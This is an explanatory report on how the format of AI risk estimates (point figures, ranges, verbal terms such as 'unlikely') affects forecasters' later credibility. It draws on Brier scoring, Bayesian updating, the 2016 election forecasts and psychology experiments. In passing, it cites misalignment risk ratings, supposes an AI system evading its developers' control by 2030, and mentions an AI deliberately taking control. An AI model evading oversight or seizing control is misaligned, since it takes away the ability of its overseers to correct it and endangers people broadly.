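# How the Format of AI Risk Estimates Affects Later Credibility and Trust

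## How AI risk estimates are reported, and what credibility means

An AI risk estimate is a judgment of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster, up to and including human extinction. Researchers and company heads give these estimates in interviews and posts, surveys collect them from thousands of specialists, and AI companies include them in formal risk reports. One person's estimate is informally called *p(doom)*, where "p" stands for probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as the subjective probability that AI will cause "existentially catastrophic outcomes for humanity", while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* calls it "a best guess". The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and on internet forums and spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. By September 2026, lawmakers and investors were also asking about it, according to Axios' *AI's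 extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That month, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views.

People report AI risk estimates in different formats, and the same person may change format from one occasion to the next. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that things would go really well but saw "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not. Two years later, in Washington, he put the risk at 25%, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. Anthropic used words rather than a number for a much narrower risk, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that help bring about a catastrophe. It called this risk "very low but not negligible".

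The format of a risk estimate may affect how an audience judges the speaker. A percentage can sound expert or falsely exact, and a word such as "unlikely" can sound modest or evasive. The audience may also revise that judgment once the outcome is known. Psychologists have tested several of these possibilities, though nearly always with hazards other than AI.

### Six formats

Six formats cover most public statements about AI risk.

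| Format | What the speaker gives | AI example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point probability | A single figure | Dario Amodei: a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Single-bound estimate | Only a minimum or only a maximum | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic: over 10% within the next decade | Axios |
| Probability range | A lower and an upper figure for one probability | Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher: 10–20% | Axios |
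| Verbal term | A word or phrase that stands for a probability | Anthropic, on one of its models: "very low but not negligible" | Anthropic |
| Mixed format | A verbal term and a number together | Amodei in 2023: "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%" | Fortune |
| Warning with no probability | A danger, with no statement of how likely it is | Jacob Coxon: "No other human activity poses this level of danger" | Axios |

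Real statements do not always fit their row. In an experiment, a mixed format pairs a graded word with its number, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)". But Amodei's "a risk" does not indicate how likely the risk is, and "maybe 10% or 20%" could be read as two point probabilities or as a range.

A single-bound estimate is consistent with very different beliefs. For example, "over 10%" is true whether the speaker privately thinks the risk is 11% or 90%. Listeners will probably assume something nearer 11%. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the psychologist Teigen (2022) used temperature forecasts to explain why. Under the ordinary rules of conversation, a speaker would have named a higher minimum if they had a much higher value in mind.

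The formats also differ in how much information they give an audience. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) ranked nine ways of expressing uncertainty by how much detail about its size each can convey. A full probability distribution came first. A single percentage is a full distribution for an event that either happens or does not, because 25% for "yes" leaves 75% for "no". Ranges came third, words that an institution has defined numerically came fourth (the UN's climate panel uses "likely" for 66–100%), and words without such definitions came fifth. Statements that don't mention uncertainty came eighth, ahead only of explicit denials that any exists. Coxon's sentence, though forceful, probably belongs in eighth place.

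A speaker can also be unsure of the evidence behind an estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues call this indirect uncertainty and distinguish it from direct uncertainty, which concerns the event itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes how Anthropic reported both in August 2026. The company raised its rating of the risk of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". For one unreleased model, it also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports.

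### Event, horizon and condition

A full estimate of AI risk specifies an event, a *horizon* (the period the forecast covers) and a condition. For example, it might give a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036 if companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly all work. P(doom) figures often leave out one or more of these parts. Hubinger's "over 10%" has an event and a horizon but no condition. Amodei's 25% has neither a condition nor a horizon, and its event is vague.

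Speakers differ most visibly in which event they mean. Axios noted that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. A broader definition can only raise the probability. A researcher who gives 5% to extinction and another 15% to a future in which people survive but lose control of society could sincerely answer either "5%" or "20%". Amodei gave the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for a middling future. He was also answering a question about his p(doom), a term he said he hated.

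Omitting the time horizon from an estimate matters just as much. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade would mean a risk of about 1.05% a year, because ten years at that rate leave a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The same 10% over a century would mean about 0.105% a year, a tenth as much. But the risk may change over time. Someone may believe that today's language models will never lead to human-level AI, but that some later design will and will be hard to control. That person could consistently give a very low estimate for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

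Suppose that catastrophe can come only from a kind of AI that nobody has yet built. The overall probability of catastrophe is then the chance that somebody builds such AI, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. If those chances are 50% and 20%, the overall probability is 10%. Two people who agree on both chances may therefore report different numbers, because one gives the overall probability (10%) and the other gives the probability of catastrophe if the AI is built (20%).

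Survey questions have the same gaps. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which specifies an event but no date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reused the question but added the word "unimpeded", which made it conditional. The audience gave far higher probabilities than the researchers had. The added word may partly explain this, but the audience had also chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

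Some speakers state the conditions for a risk without giving numbers. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that if people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He added, "If that happens then most people could die." He gives a condition for each of these two steps, but indicates how likely they are only with the words "I expect" and "could".

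### Precision about a probability and precision about an outcome

The forecasts "10% by 2036" and "it will happen in 2027" are precise about different things. The first gives an exact probability but leaves the outcome open, since the event could happen in any year up to 2036 and most likely will not happen by then. The second gives an exact year but no probability, so a listener will probably take it as close to certain.

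Research on communication has mostly treated probabilities and ranges separately, as Teigen pointed out. Some studies look at probabilities attached to a single outcome ("2 mm of rain is likely"), and others look at ranges of possible outcomes ("0–4 mm of rain"). Forecasters can combine the two, as in "0–4 mm of rain is very likely". Someone forecasting AI progress can likewise say that human-level AI will very likely arrive between 2030 and 2040.

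The word "range" can mean either a probability range, such as 10–25%, or a *date range*, which gives the first and last dates for an event. Jenkins, Harris and Lark explain in a footnote to *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, a set of experiments on forecasts of natural hazards, that by "range" they mean "10–30% likelihood" and not "3–5 km".

A wider date range is more likely to contain the date on which an event happens, so a forecaster can reduce the chance of being wrong by being vaguer. Widening a probability range does not have this effect, because the event either happens or does not, and neither outcome lies inside or outside a range such as 10–25%. Findings from an experiment on how people react to wide or narrow ranges of dates, distances or rainfall therefore cannot be applied to percentages without further argument.

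Narrowing an interval lowers the chance that the outcome will fall within it. But according to Teigen, less numerate people tend to think that narrow intervals and high probabilities go together.

### Why audiences judge the speaker

Hardly anyone who hears a p(doom) figure can check it. Laypeople are often in this position with science. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* explains that people who cannot judge "what is true" usually ask "whom to believe" instead, and defer to someone with deeper knowledge. They can still assess the expert, and *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* lists three things people consider: knowledge of the subject, adherence to the rules of the profession, and concern for other people's interests.

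Experts can usually check each other's forecasts of ordinary hazards. A volcanologist's forecast, for example, draws on earlier eruptions, and another volcanologist can review it. An AI catastrophe has no earlier cases, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Each estimate therefore sums up one person's view of matters such as how fast AI will develop and how hard alignment will be. Other specialists can criticize the reasoning behind a 10% estimate, but they have no agreed procedure for showing that it should be 3%. Presumably they too rely at least partly on their opinion of the person who gave it.

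The format of an AI risk estimate can affect how credible the speaker seems. People can easily see whether a speaker has given a number or a word, and they often take precision as a sign of expertise, as Jenkins and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work.

### How researchers measure credibility

*Credibility* is how far an audience believes a source, and researchers usually measure it as trust plus perceived expertise. Jenkins and colleagues asked participants "How knowledgeable does the expert seem?" and how much they trusted the expert to be giving "complete and unbiased information". Participants answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two answers to get a credibility score.

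In their first experiment, participants read a volcanologist's forecast that a lava flow was unlikely to reach a certain distance, and rated the volcanologist. They rated the volcanologist again after learning that the lava had gone that far. The researchers were mainly interested in how much the ratings changed. Because people do not always act on the trust they say they have, the researchers also asked whether a nearby city should evacuate. They asked this before revealing the outcome, and again in a scene set two years later, when the same volcanologist made the same forecast.

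An average of two answers can hide the difference between a speaker who scores 5 for knowledge and 1 for trust and a speaker who scores 3 for both. Other researchers divide the concept more finely. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* draws on a review that found four dimensions: competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. The finer division suits AI because many of the best-known speakers work for companies that sell it. Axios reported that some people took Hubinger's estimate for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. A person can suspect that and still think Hubinger knows the subject thoroughly.

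Trust in the source is also separate from trust in the number. A listener may regard 10–20% as guesswork and still consider Hinton honest and well informed. Another may distrust a company head but find their estimate of 25% plausible after hearing similar figures elsewhere. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) measured the two separately, asking participants how reliable and trustworthy a published figure was, and then how trustworthy the writers of the report were. In the first experiment, with 1,122 people, a sentence admitting that the true figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust in the number by 1.01 points and trust in the writers by only 0.36. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* also measures them separately. A study that reports a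 single "trust" score may therefore be measuring either one, and only trust in the source bears directly on a forecaster's standing.

The figures in that first experiment were for British unemployment, tigers in India and past global warming. Nearly all the experiments on format and credibility concern subjects like these, or hazards such as eruptions and floods. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) does test messages about the risks of AI, but it measures how much people trust large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for health information, not how much they trust the person giving the warning.

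Applying the older findings to AI forecasters is therefore an inference, and it is weaker for some speakers than for others. The volcanologist in the lava experiment was unknown to participants, had no evident stake in the forecast, and could point to the volcano's recent history. Audiences for AI estimates often know who the speaker is and who pays them, and they have no past catastrophes to compare the figure with.

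## When a probability forecast can be called wrong

If a researcher gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 and none happens, the researcher may look wrong, even though they considered that outcome 90% likely. A catastrophe would not refute the estimate either, since events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A single outcome can refute a probability only if the forecaster gave 0% to something that happened or 100% to something that did not.

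Forecasts of everyday events can be checked because forecasters make many of them. If a meteorologist announces a 10% chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. Rain on 60 of them would be strong evidence that the meteorologist's 10% forecasts are too low. The agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called *calibration*, and one event is not enough to measure it.

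*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) contrasts probability forecasters with "clairvoyants", who attach no probability to their predictions and are either right or wrong. For everyone else, accuracy is a matter of degree. If it rains, a forecaster who said 90% was more accurate than one who said 60%. In experiments, psychologists still label a forecast "inaccurate" when the less probable outcome happens. By that standard, a volcanologist who gives lava a 20% chance of reaching a town is inaccurate if the lava gets there. The forecast appears to have failed, but the outcome is only weak evidence that 20% was a bad estimate.

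### The Brier score

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a standard way to grade a single forecast. Merrill, Lee and Karger write it as (p − y)² in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

| Stated probability of catastrophe | Score if nothing happens | Score if it happens |
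|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

After a quiet decade, then, someone who said 10% has a very good score, and someone who said 99% has a terrible one.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 10% can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 if they report 10%, and 0.10 if they report 0% or 20%. The expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q is the belief and p the report, and it is lowest when p equals q. Mean absolute error, another measure that Collins and Mandel mention, lacks this property. Under that measure, the same person would expect 0.18 if they reported 10% and 0.10 if they reported 0%, which would be their best expected score.

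Many p(doom) figures cannot be given a Brier score, because a score requires an exact probability, a defined event and a date. That rules out Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" and Dario Amodei's 25%. In the remark that Axios reported, Amodei spoke only of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes him as having estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, so people may later judge him on a forecast he did not make.

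### What a quiet decade should do to a listener's trust

A Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy but does not determine how much a listener should now trust the forecaster. The listener can judge that using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence.

Suppose a listener hears one source give a 10% chance of catastrophe within the decade and another give 0.1%. The listener is sure that one of them has the right probability and thinks each is equally likely to be the one. If no catastrophe occurs, the 10% source will have given that outcome a probability of 0.9, and the 0.1% source will have given it 0.999. The listener's confidence in the 10% source should therefore fall from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%.

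A source that gave a higher probability would lose more credibility. If the alarming figure had been 50%, the listener's confidence would drop to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.999), about 33%. If it had been 99%, confidence would drop to about 1%. So a rational listener should trust someone who said 10% only slightly less, someone who said 50% noticeably less, and someone who said 99% hardly at all.

The listener's view of the danger should hardly change either. At the start, averaging the two sources gives a 5.05% chance of catastrophe. If both sources repeat their figures for the following decade, the new average is 4.8%. Confidence in the 10% source would fall below 5% only after 29 consecutive, independent results without a catastrophe.

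In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning to his loved ones on X, which Deccan Chronicle reported under the headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. If both figures are about the same event, which is doubtful, a listener who initially finds them equally credible should have 33% confidence in the 50% figure once 2030 has passed without a catastrophe. An estimate with a single bound, such as "over 10%", doesn't determine how much confidence the listener should lose. If it meant 11%, a decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence against it, but if it meant 90%, the same decade should cut the same listener's confidence to 9%.

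All this assumes that the absence of catastrophe is the only evidence. A real listener would also see ten years of accidents, near misses and safety research, and could reasonably change their mind a great deal because of them.

### The 2016 US election forecasts

Millions of people followed forecasters' probabilities for the 2016 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won. FiveThirtyEight, the site run by the statistician Nate Silver, gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance and Trump 28.6%, according to Mic's *2016 election forecasters*. The Huffington Post's model gave Clinton about 98%.

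How much an upset should reduce trust in a forecaster depends on the alternatives. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score was 0.51 and the Huffington Post's was 0.96, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. But FiveThirtyEight had given the actual result a probability of 0.286, while the Huffington Post had given it 0.02, so a listener who was evenly split between them beforehand should have ended up about 93% confident in FiveThirtyEight. If the rival forecast had been 50%, the listener's confidence in FiveThirtyEight should have fallen from 50% to 36%.

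The forecasters agreed about who was ahead. Votamatic (2016), a poll analysis site, noted that every poll-based model had the same best guess, with Clinton winning the same states and 323 electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight trusted the polls less. The Princeton Election Consortium, another forecasting group, explained afterwards that it had assumed the polls might all be off in the same direction by less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight had allowed for about four. The Princeton group's forecaster, Sam Wang, wrote that "the mistake was mine". This assumption strongly affects the forecast. If a candidate leads by 2.2 points and errors follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is about 71% when the typical error is four points and about 99% when it is one.

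FiveThirtyEight recalled that it "took weeks of abuse" before the vote from people who thought it was overrating Trump's chances. After the vote, Mic listed its 71.4% chance of a Clinton win among the signs that had "predicted a victory" for her. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reviewed the forecasts by asking which states each had called correctly. Silver objected to the story of a catastrophic failure. In remarks that Appalachian State University reproduces, he noted that his site had given Trump 3 chances in 10 when others gave him 1 in 100.

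BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* shows how much the method of grading matters. Wang, who had set his uncertainty too low, came first on a plain count of states called correctly, with 46 and the District of Columbia, while FiveThirtyEight and almost everyone else had 45. BuzzFeed warned that such a count ignores the difference between a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast. The fifty states are also not separate tests, because the polls missed in the same direction in many of them.

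This evidence comes from journalists and the forecasters themselves, and none of it measured public opinion. It does suggest that people round probabilities to 0% or 100% when they look back. If they did the same with AI, a forecaster who said 10% would benefit, because people would remember the forecast as "no catastrophe". But someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction is usually trying to warn people, and an audience may well remember the warning and forget the number.

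### Forecasts of extinction

A forecaster who gave Trump a 29% chance of winning the 2016 election could point to that number after he won. No forecaster could do this after human extinction, because nobody would be left to give them credit. If extinction does not happen, people can still accuse the forecaster of raising a false alarm.

*The problem with P(doom)*, a column by the economist Tim Harford (2026), describes how Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments famous, wanted experts to tie their predictions to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone dies. He also tells of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose method did not work especially well, but who advertised the forecasts that had come true. A forecaster of extinction could not do the same, because no one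 would survive if the forecast came true.

In the Bayesian example, a catastrophe would have raised the listener's confidence in the 10% source from 50% to 99%, while a decade without one lowers it only to 47%. If the catastrophe is extinction, no listener survives to make the upward update. People who warn of extinction can therefore only lose standing as their deadlines pass, while people who dismiss the risk can gain a little and will never be shown wrong.

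Forecasters who care about their later reputation have a reason to give low figures, or to choose horizons that outlast their careers. But Harford lists attention among the common reasons for making a prediction, and a high figure probably attracts more attention when it is announced. It isn't obvious which incentive is stronger for any given forecaster.

If the 10% risk is spread evenly over the decade, a listener who starts out evenly split on whether the forecast is right should lose only about a quarter of a percentage point of confidence in it with each uneventful year. An audience that treats every such year as another false alarm is overreacting.

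Some definitions of p(doom) include events that many people would survive, so the forecasts could still be checked afterward. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, counts as a catastrophe any event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which could leave billions of people alive.

### Warnings that people act on

A warning can also fail to come true because people listened to it. If a government hears that the risk of a disaster over the next decade is 10% and imposes safeguards that cut it to 1%, the decade will probably pass without one. From the outside, this looks the same as a decade in which the risk was always low.

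Forecasters can guard against this by giving separate probabilities with and without action to reduce the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, did so for 24 kinds of AI risk. It compared "business as usual", in which current trends continue, with a scenario in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. MIT Sloan reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual, but only five if those efforts are made. Catastrophic harm here means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something comparable.

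Only one of the two scenarios can happen. If governments make the efforts, nobody will be able to score the business-as-usual figures. It may also be hard to agree on which scenario happened. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have swayed the experts' answers. The short description probably improved the answers, but it left room for later argument about whether the world had made "pragmatic" efforts.

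If a forecaster gives the risk both with and without safeguards, listeners can use Bayes' rule to judge the forecast that applied. Suppose a source said the risk over a decade was 10% without safeguards and 1% with them, and a rival said 0.1% either way. If safeguards are adopted and the predicted event doesn't happen, a listener's confidence in the source falls only from 50% to 49.8%. A source who gave only the 10% figure could later claim that the warning had worked, but so could someone whose warning had been baseless, and the audience couldn't tell them apart.

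Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build empires, to test whether AI forecasters can handle "what if" questions in general. Researchers can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and play on to see what would have happened otherwise. These tests do not directly show whether any particular warning about AI was justified. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

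### Forecasting smaller losses

Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction after the event, so some researchers propose forecasting lesser harms from AI. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, an earlier plan for forecasting tournaments, called for holding forecasters strictly accountable for short-term accuracy and developing new methods for long-term debates. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts.

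The Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the four forecasts and their median. At launch, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts gave 2% when the Institute asked them a similar question a few months earlier. The models run again every week, which may be why Harford's column gave a figure of under 5% for 2050.

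The more useful part of AIRO for judging forecasters is its series of smaller thresholds, which covers cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents of misalignment. One such threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees an advantage in smaller losses because people can observe them, and this "might well tell us something about larger risks". Human panels also answer such questions. In the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be roughly 52% higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

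So far there is little sign that skill at short-term questions identifies the people with the best views on extinction. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve was uncorrelated with participants' estimates of long-term risk. Accuracy may still be relevant, but the accurate forecasters had no shared view of the long-term risks.

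A forecaster who extrapolates from small losses to large ones also has to assume how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Killing 10% of humanity means over 800 million deaths, about 8,000 times the 100,000 in AIRO's threshold. If every tenfold increase in size makes a disaster ten times rarer, the larger one is about 8,000 times less likely, but if it makes a disaster only about three times rarer, the larger one is about 90 times less likely. Two forecasters could therefore be equally accurate about the small disasters and differ nearly a hundredfold about the large one. Both calculations also depend on the large disaster being a scaled-up version of the small ones. An AI system that deliberately takes control might not resemble a costly cyberattack at all, and AIRO's smaller thresholds can be reached through financial damage without any deaths.

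Merrill and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a related problem when they gave AI models the rising part of simulated epidemics, each of which later declined when a public-health measure cut transmission. The more capable models projected more growth and made worse forecasts overall, mainly because the upper end of their predicted range was far too high. The same pattern appeared with real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. But when the researchers scored forecasts from their Freeciv tests only on whether a quantity would pass one chosen threshold, the more capable models did better. A forecaster can therefore be good at predicting whether losses will exceed a given amount but bad at predicting how large they might get.

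If AIRO's models have the same bias, their catastrophe figures may be too high. But they were forecasting a different sort of thing, and the record on AI progress suggests the opposite error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Alexander gives an example from the summer of 2026, when leading forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. A single outcome no more refutes that 5% than it refutes FiveThirtyEight's 29%. But Alexander says the forecasters have erred in the same direction every year, and that does count against them. Faster progress need not mean more harm, so it is hard to say whether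 AIRO's figures are biased, or in which direction.

The size of a loss may matter less than whether people who disagree about extinction also disagree about that loss. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions, chosen for how much the answers would change a person's view of the long-term risk. Suppose the 10% source from the earlier example gives a 60% chance that some AI system will evade its developers' control by 2030, and the 0.1% source gives 20%. A listener who starts out evenly split between the sources should become 75% confident in the 10% source if this happens and 33% confident if it does not. Either change is far larger than the three points that a decade of survival would justify.

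## How words and numbers point towards or away from an event

A forecaster who calls rain "unlikely" and one who gives "a 20% chance" of rain may have the same probability in mind, but "unlikely" makes people think of a dry day, while "a 20% chance" makes them think of a wet one. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its *directionality*. "Unlikely" and "doubtful" have negative directionality because they direct attention to the event not happening. "A small chance" has positive directionality, and percentages usually do too, even low ones.

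Researchers can find a phrase's direction by having people finish a sentence that contains it. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave 301 people in the UK the start of a flood forecast and a choice of two reasons to complete it. When the forecast described a flood as "unlikely", 91% chose the reason against a flood, which was that the area was far from the river. When it described "a small possibility" of a flood, only 21% chose that reason, and the rest chose the reason for a flood. Yet participants interpreted the two phrases as similar probabilities, about 19% and 15% respectively.

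In another of their experiments, which included numbers, 802 people read one of four forecasts about whether global warming would reach 3°C. Of those who read "a 10–33% probability", 79% thought the forecast focused on warming reaching that level, compared with 34% of those who read "unlikely". But words can point towards an event too, and 75% of those who read "a small probability" thought the forecast focused on warming reaching 3°C. Participants also guessed that 62 out of 100 scientists would agree with the numerical forecast and 42 with the "unlikely" one. Their concern about climate change hardly differed between versions, so drawing attention to a danger does not necessarily alarm people.

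Estimates that give only a lower or upper limit also point towards or away from an event. In Teigen's example, "more than 100 people" suggests a good turnout and "less than 200" suggests a poor one, though a crowd of 150 fits both. Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" for an AI catastrophe probably points towards the catastrophe more firmly than a plain "10%" would, while "less than 15%" would point away from it. A speaker who thinks the risk is 12% could truthfully say either "over 10%" or "less than 15%".

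Audiences can judge a forecast by whether it points towards or away from an event, without considering the probability. If the event happens, "unlikely" seems to have pointed the wrong way, while "a 20% chance" raised the possibility. If it doesn't happen, "unlikely" looks right and "a 20% chance" looks like a needless worry.

### Lava, floodwater and forest fires

All three experiments by Jenkins and colleagues ended with the less likely outcome, so every forecaster appeared to be wrong. In the first, the lava experiment, 291 people each read one version of a volcanologist's forecast. The volcanologist gave the likelihood of the lava extending 3.5 km in words ("unlikely"), as a number ("20% likelihood"), or in one of two mixed formats, "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)".

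The volcanologist's credibility ratings fell in every format once participants learned that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 km. They fell most for "unlikely" alone and least for "20% likelihood" alone. Adding a number after the word did little to limit the drop, and ratings fell significantly more for "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than for the number alone. When the number came before the word, the drop was between those for the word alone and the number alone.

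Earlier studies that Jenkins and colleagues describe may explain why the order matters. People in those studies looked at a chart of possible distances and completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". They did the same with "unlikely (20%)", but hardly at all when the number came first. Once people have read "unlikely", they apparently give too little weight to the number after it.

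Participants in the lava experiment also rated how correct the forecast had been. The formats ranked in the same order, but the differences were larger. Format accounted for about 22% of the variation in correctness ratings, after setting other factors aside, and about 8% of the variation in how much credibility the volcanologist lost. The wording seems to have affected opinions of the forecast more than opinions of the volcanologist, although the two measures are not strictly comparable, because one is a single rating and the other is the change between two ratings. A second sample of 300 people gave the same results on both measures.

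The second experiment (243 people) replaced the volcano with a flood or a forest fire and added a probability range, "10–30% likelihood". The researchers chose these hazards because people in a pilot study thought floods were more predictable than fires. Both numerical formats lost less credibility than "unlikely", and the range did not differ significantly from the single figure. The researchers had expected the range to lose less credibility, on the theory that audiences dislike more precision than a subject allows. The type of hazard made no difference.

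In the third experiment, 246 people saw only numerical estimates of 20%, 10–30% or 15–25%. The researchers again found no significant differences between formats in credibility, correctness or how worried people were. With about 80 people per format, though, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller advantage or disadvantage of ranges.

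Less numerate participants judged the forecaster more harshly in this third experiment, mainly when the forecast was about the fire. Their ratings fell by 1.07 points on the five-point scale after the fire and by 0.62 after the flood. Jenkins and colleagues caution that even their "less numerate" group was fairly good with numbers.

Format had no robust effect on credibility in any of the three experiments before anyone learned the outcome. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2017), had found the same. It also tested forecasts of likely events that did not happen, and for these the numerical format had no advantage, even after the forecasts appeared to have failed.

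### Effects on decisions

Format changed what people said about the forecaster, but Jenkins and colleagues found no clear effect on what people chose to do. In the lava story, participants initially favoured evacuating the city before the lava arrived, and they favoured it more strongly when the volcanologist repeated the forecast two years later. The shift was much the same in every format. Many explained that it was "better to be safe than sorry", a view that was easy to take because the evacuation was hypothetical and they would not have had to pay for it.

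The later experiments therefore measured how much people would pay for insurance. Participants imagined owning a house with contents worth £5,000 and said whether they would pay various amounts between £600 and £1,200 to insure them. If the chance of losing everything is 20%, the expected loss is £1,000, so these amounts covered the range where a careful buyer might hesitate. Participants would pay more after the disaster than before it, but format made no overall difference. In the third experiment, among participants who had seen the single figure, highly numerate people raised the amount they would pay by £166 and less numerate people by £85. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it did not appear with either range.

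Wording did affect decisions when people made many decisions and saw the results. In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020), 55 people each played a landslide expert and chose 48 times whether to evacuate an area. Some forecasts used the negative terms of the UN's climate panel, such as "unlikely", and others used positive terms of similar meaning, such as "a small probability". A correct evacuation earned 20 points and a needless one lost 5. Staying put lost 50 points if the landslide came and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of a landslide, evacuating scores better on average when 20p − 5(1 − p) > −50p, that is, when p is above 1/15, or about 7%.

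With the negative terms, people failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11% of decisions, compared with 6% with the positive terms. They also made fewer unnecessary evacuations (17% against 31%). They made fewer mistakes in total but ended up with fewer points, because failing to evacuate before a landslide lost more points than evacuating unnecessarily. "Unlikely" had discouraged them from acting on small risks that were well worth acting on.

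Participants then imagined that a community had relied on one of these forecasts, did not evacuate and suffered many casualties. They blamed the forecaster more, and said they would trust the forecaster less next time, if the forecast had used a negative term. Because both versions were verbal, a preference for precise numbers cannot explain the difference. But Juanchich and colleagues did not ask about blame or trust after a needless evacuation, when one would expect positive terms to lead to more blame and less trust.

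### A share price that rises or falls

The results of Jenkins and colleagues have two possible explanations. People may prefer numbers, so that a numerical forecaster should do better whether or not the event happens. Or they may compare the direction of the forecast with the outcome, so that a forecaster who says "unlikely" should do better when the event does not happen. Experiments in which the unlikely event always happens cannot separate these explanations, because the numerical forecaster should do better under both.

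In the first of two experiments by Collins and Mandel, 258 Americans and Canadians read a financial adviser's forecast for the shares of a fictional company, Bayosia Corp. The adviser said that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants read that they had followed the forecast, buying the shares if the probability was high and staying out if it was low. They then learned that the price had risen or fallen substantially, leaving them richer or poorer than if they had done the opposite.

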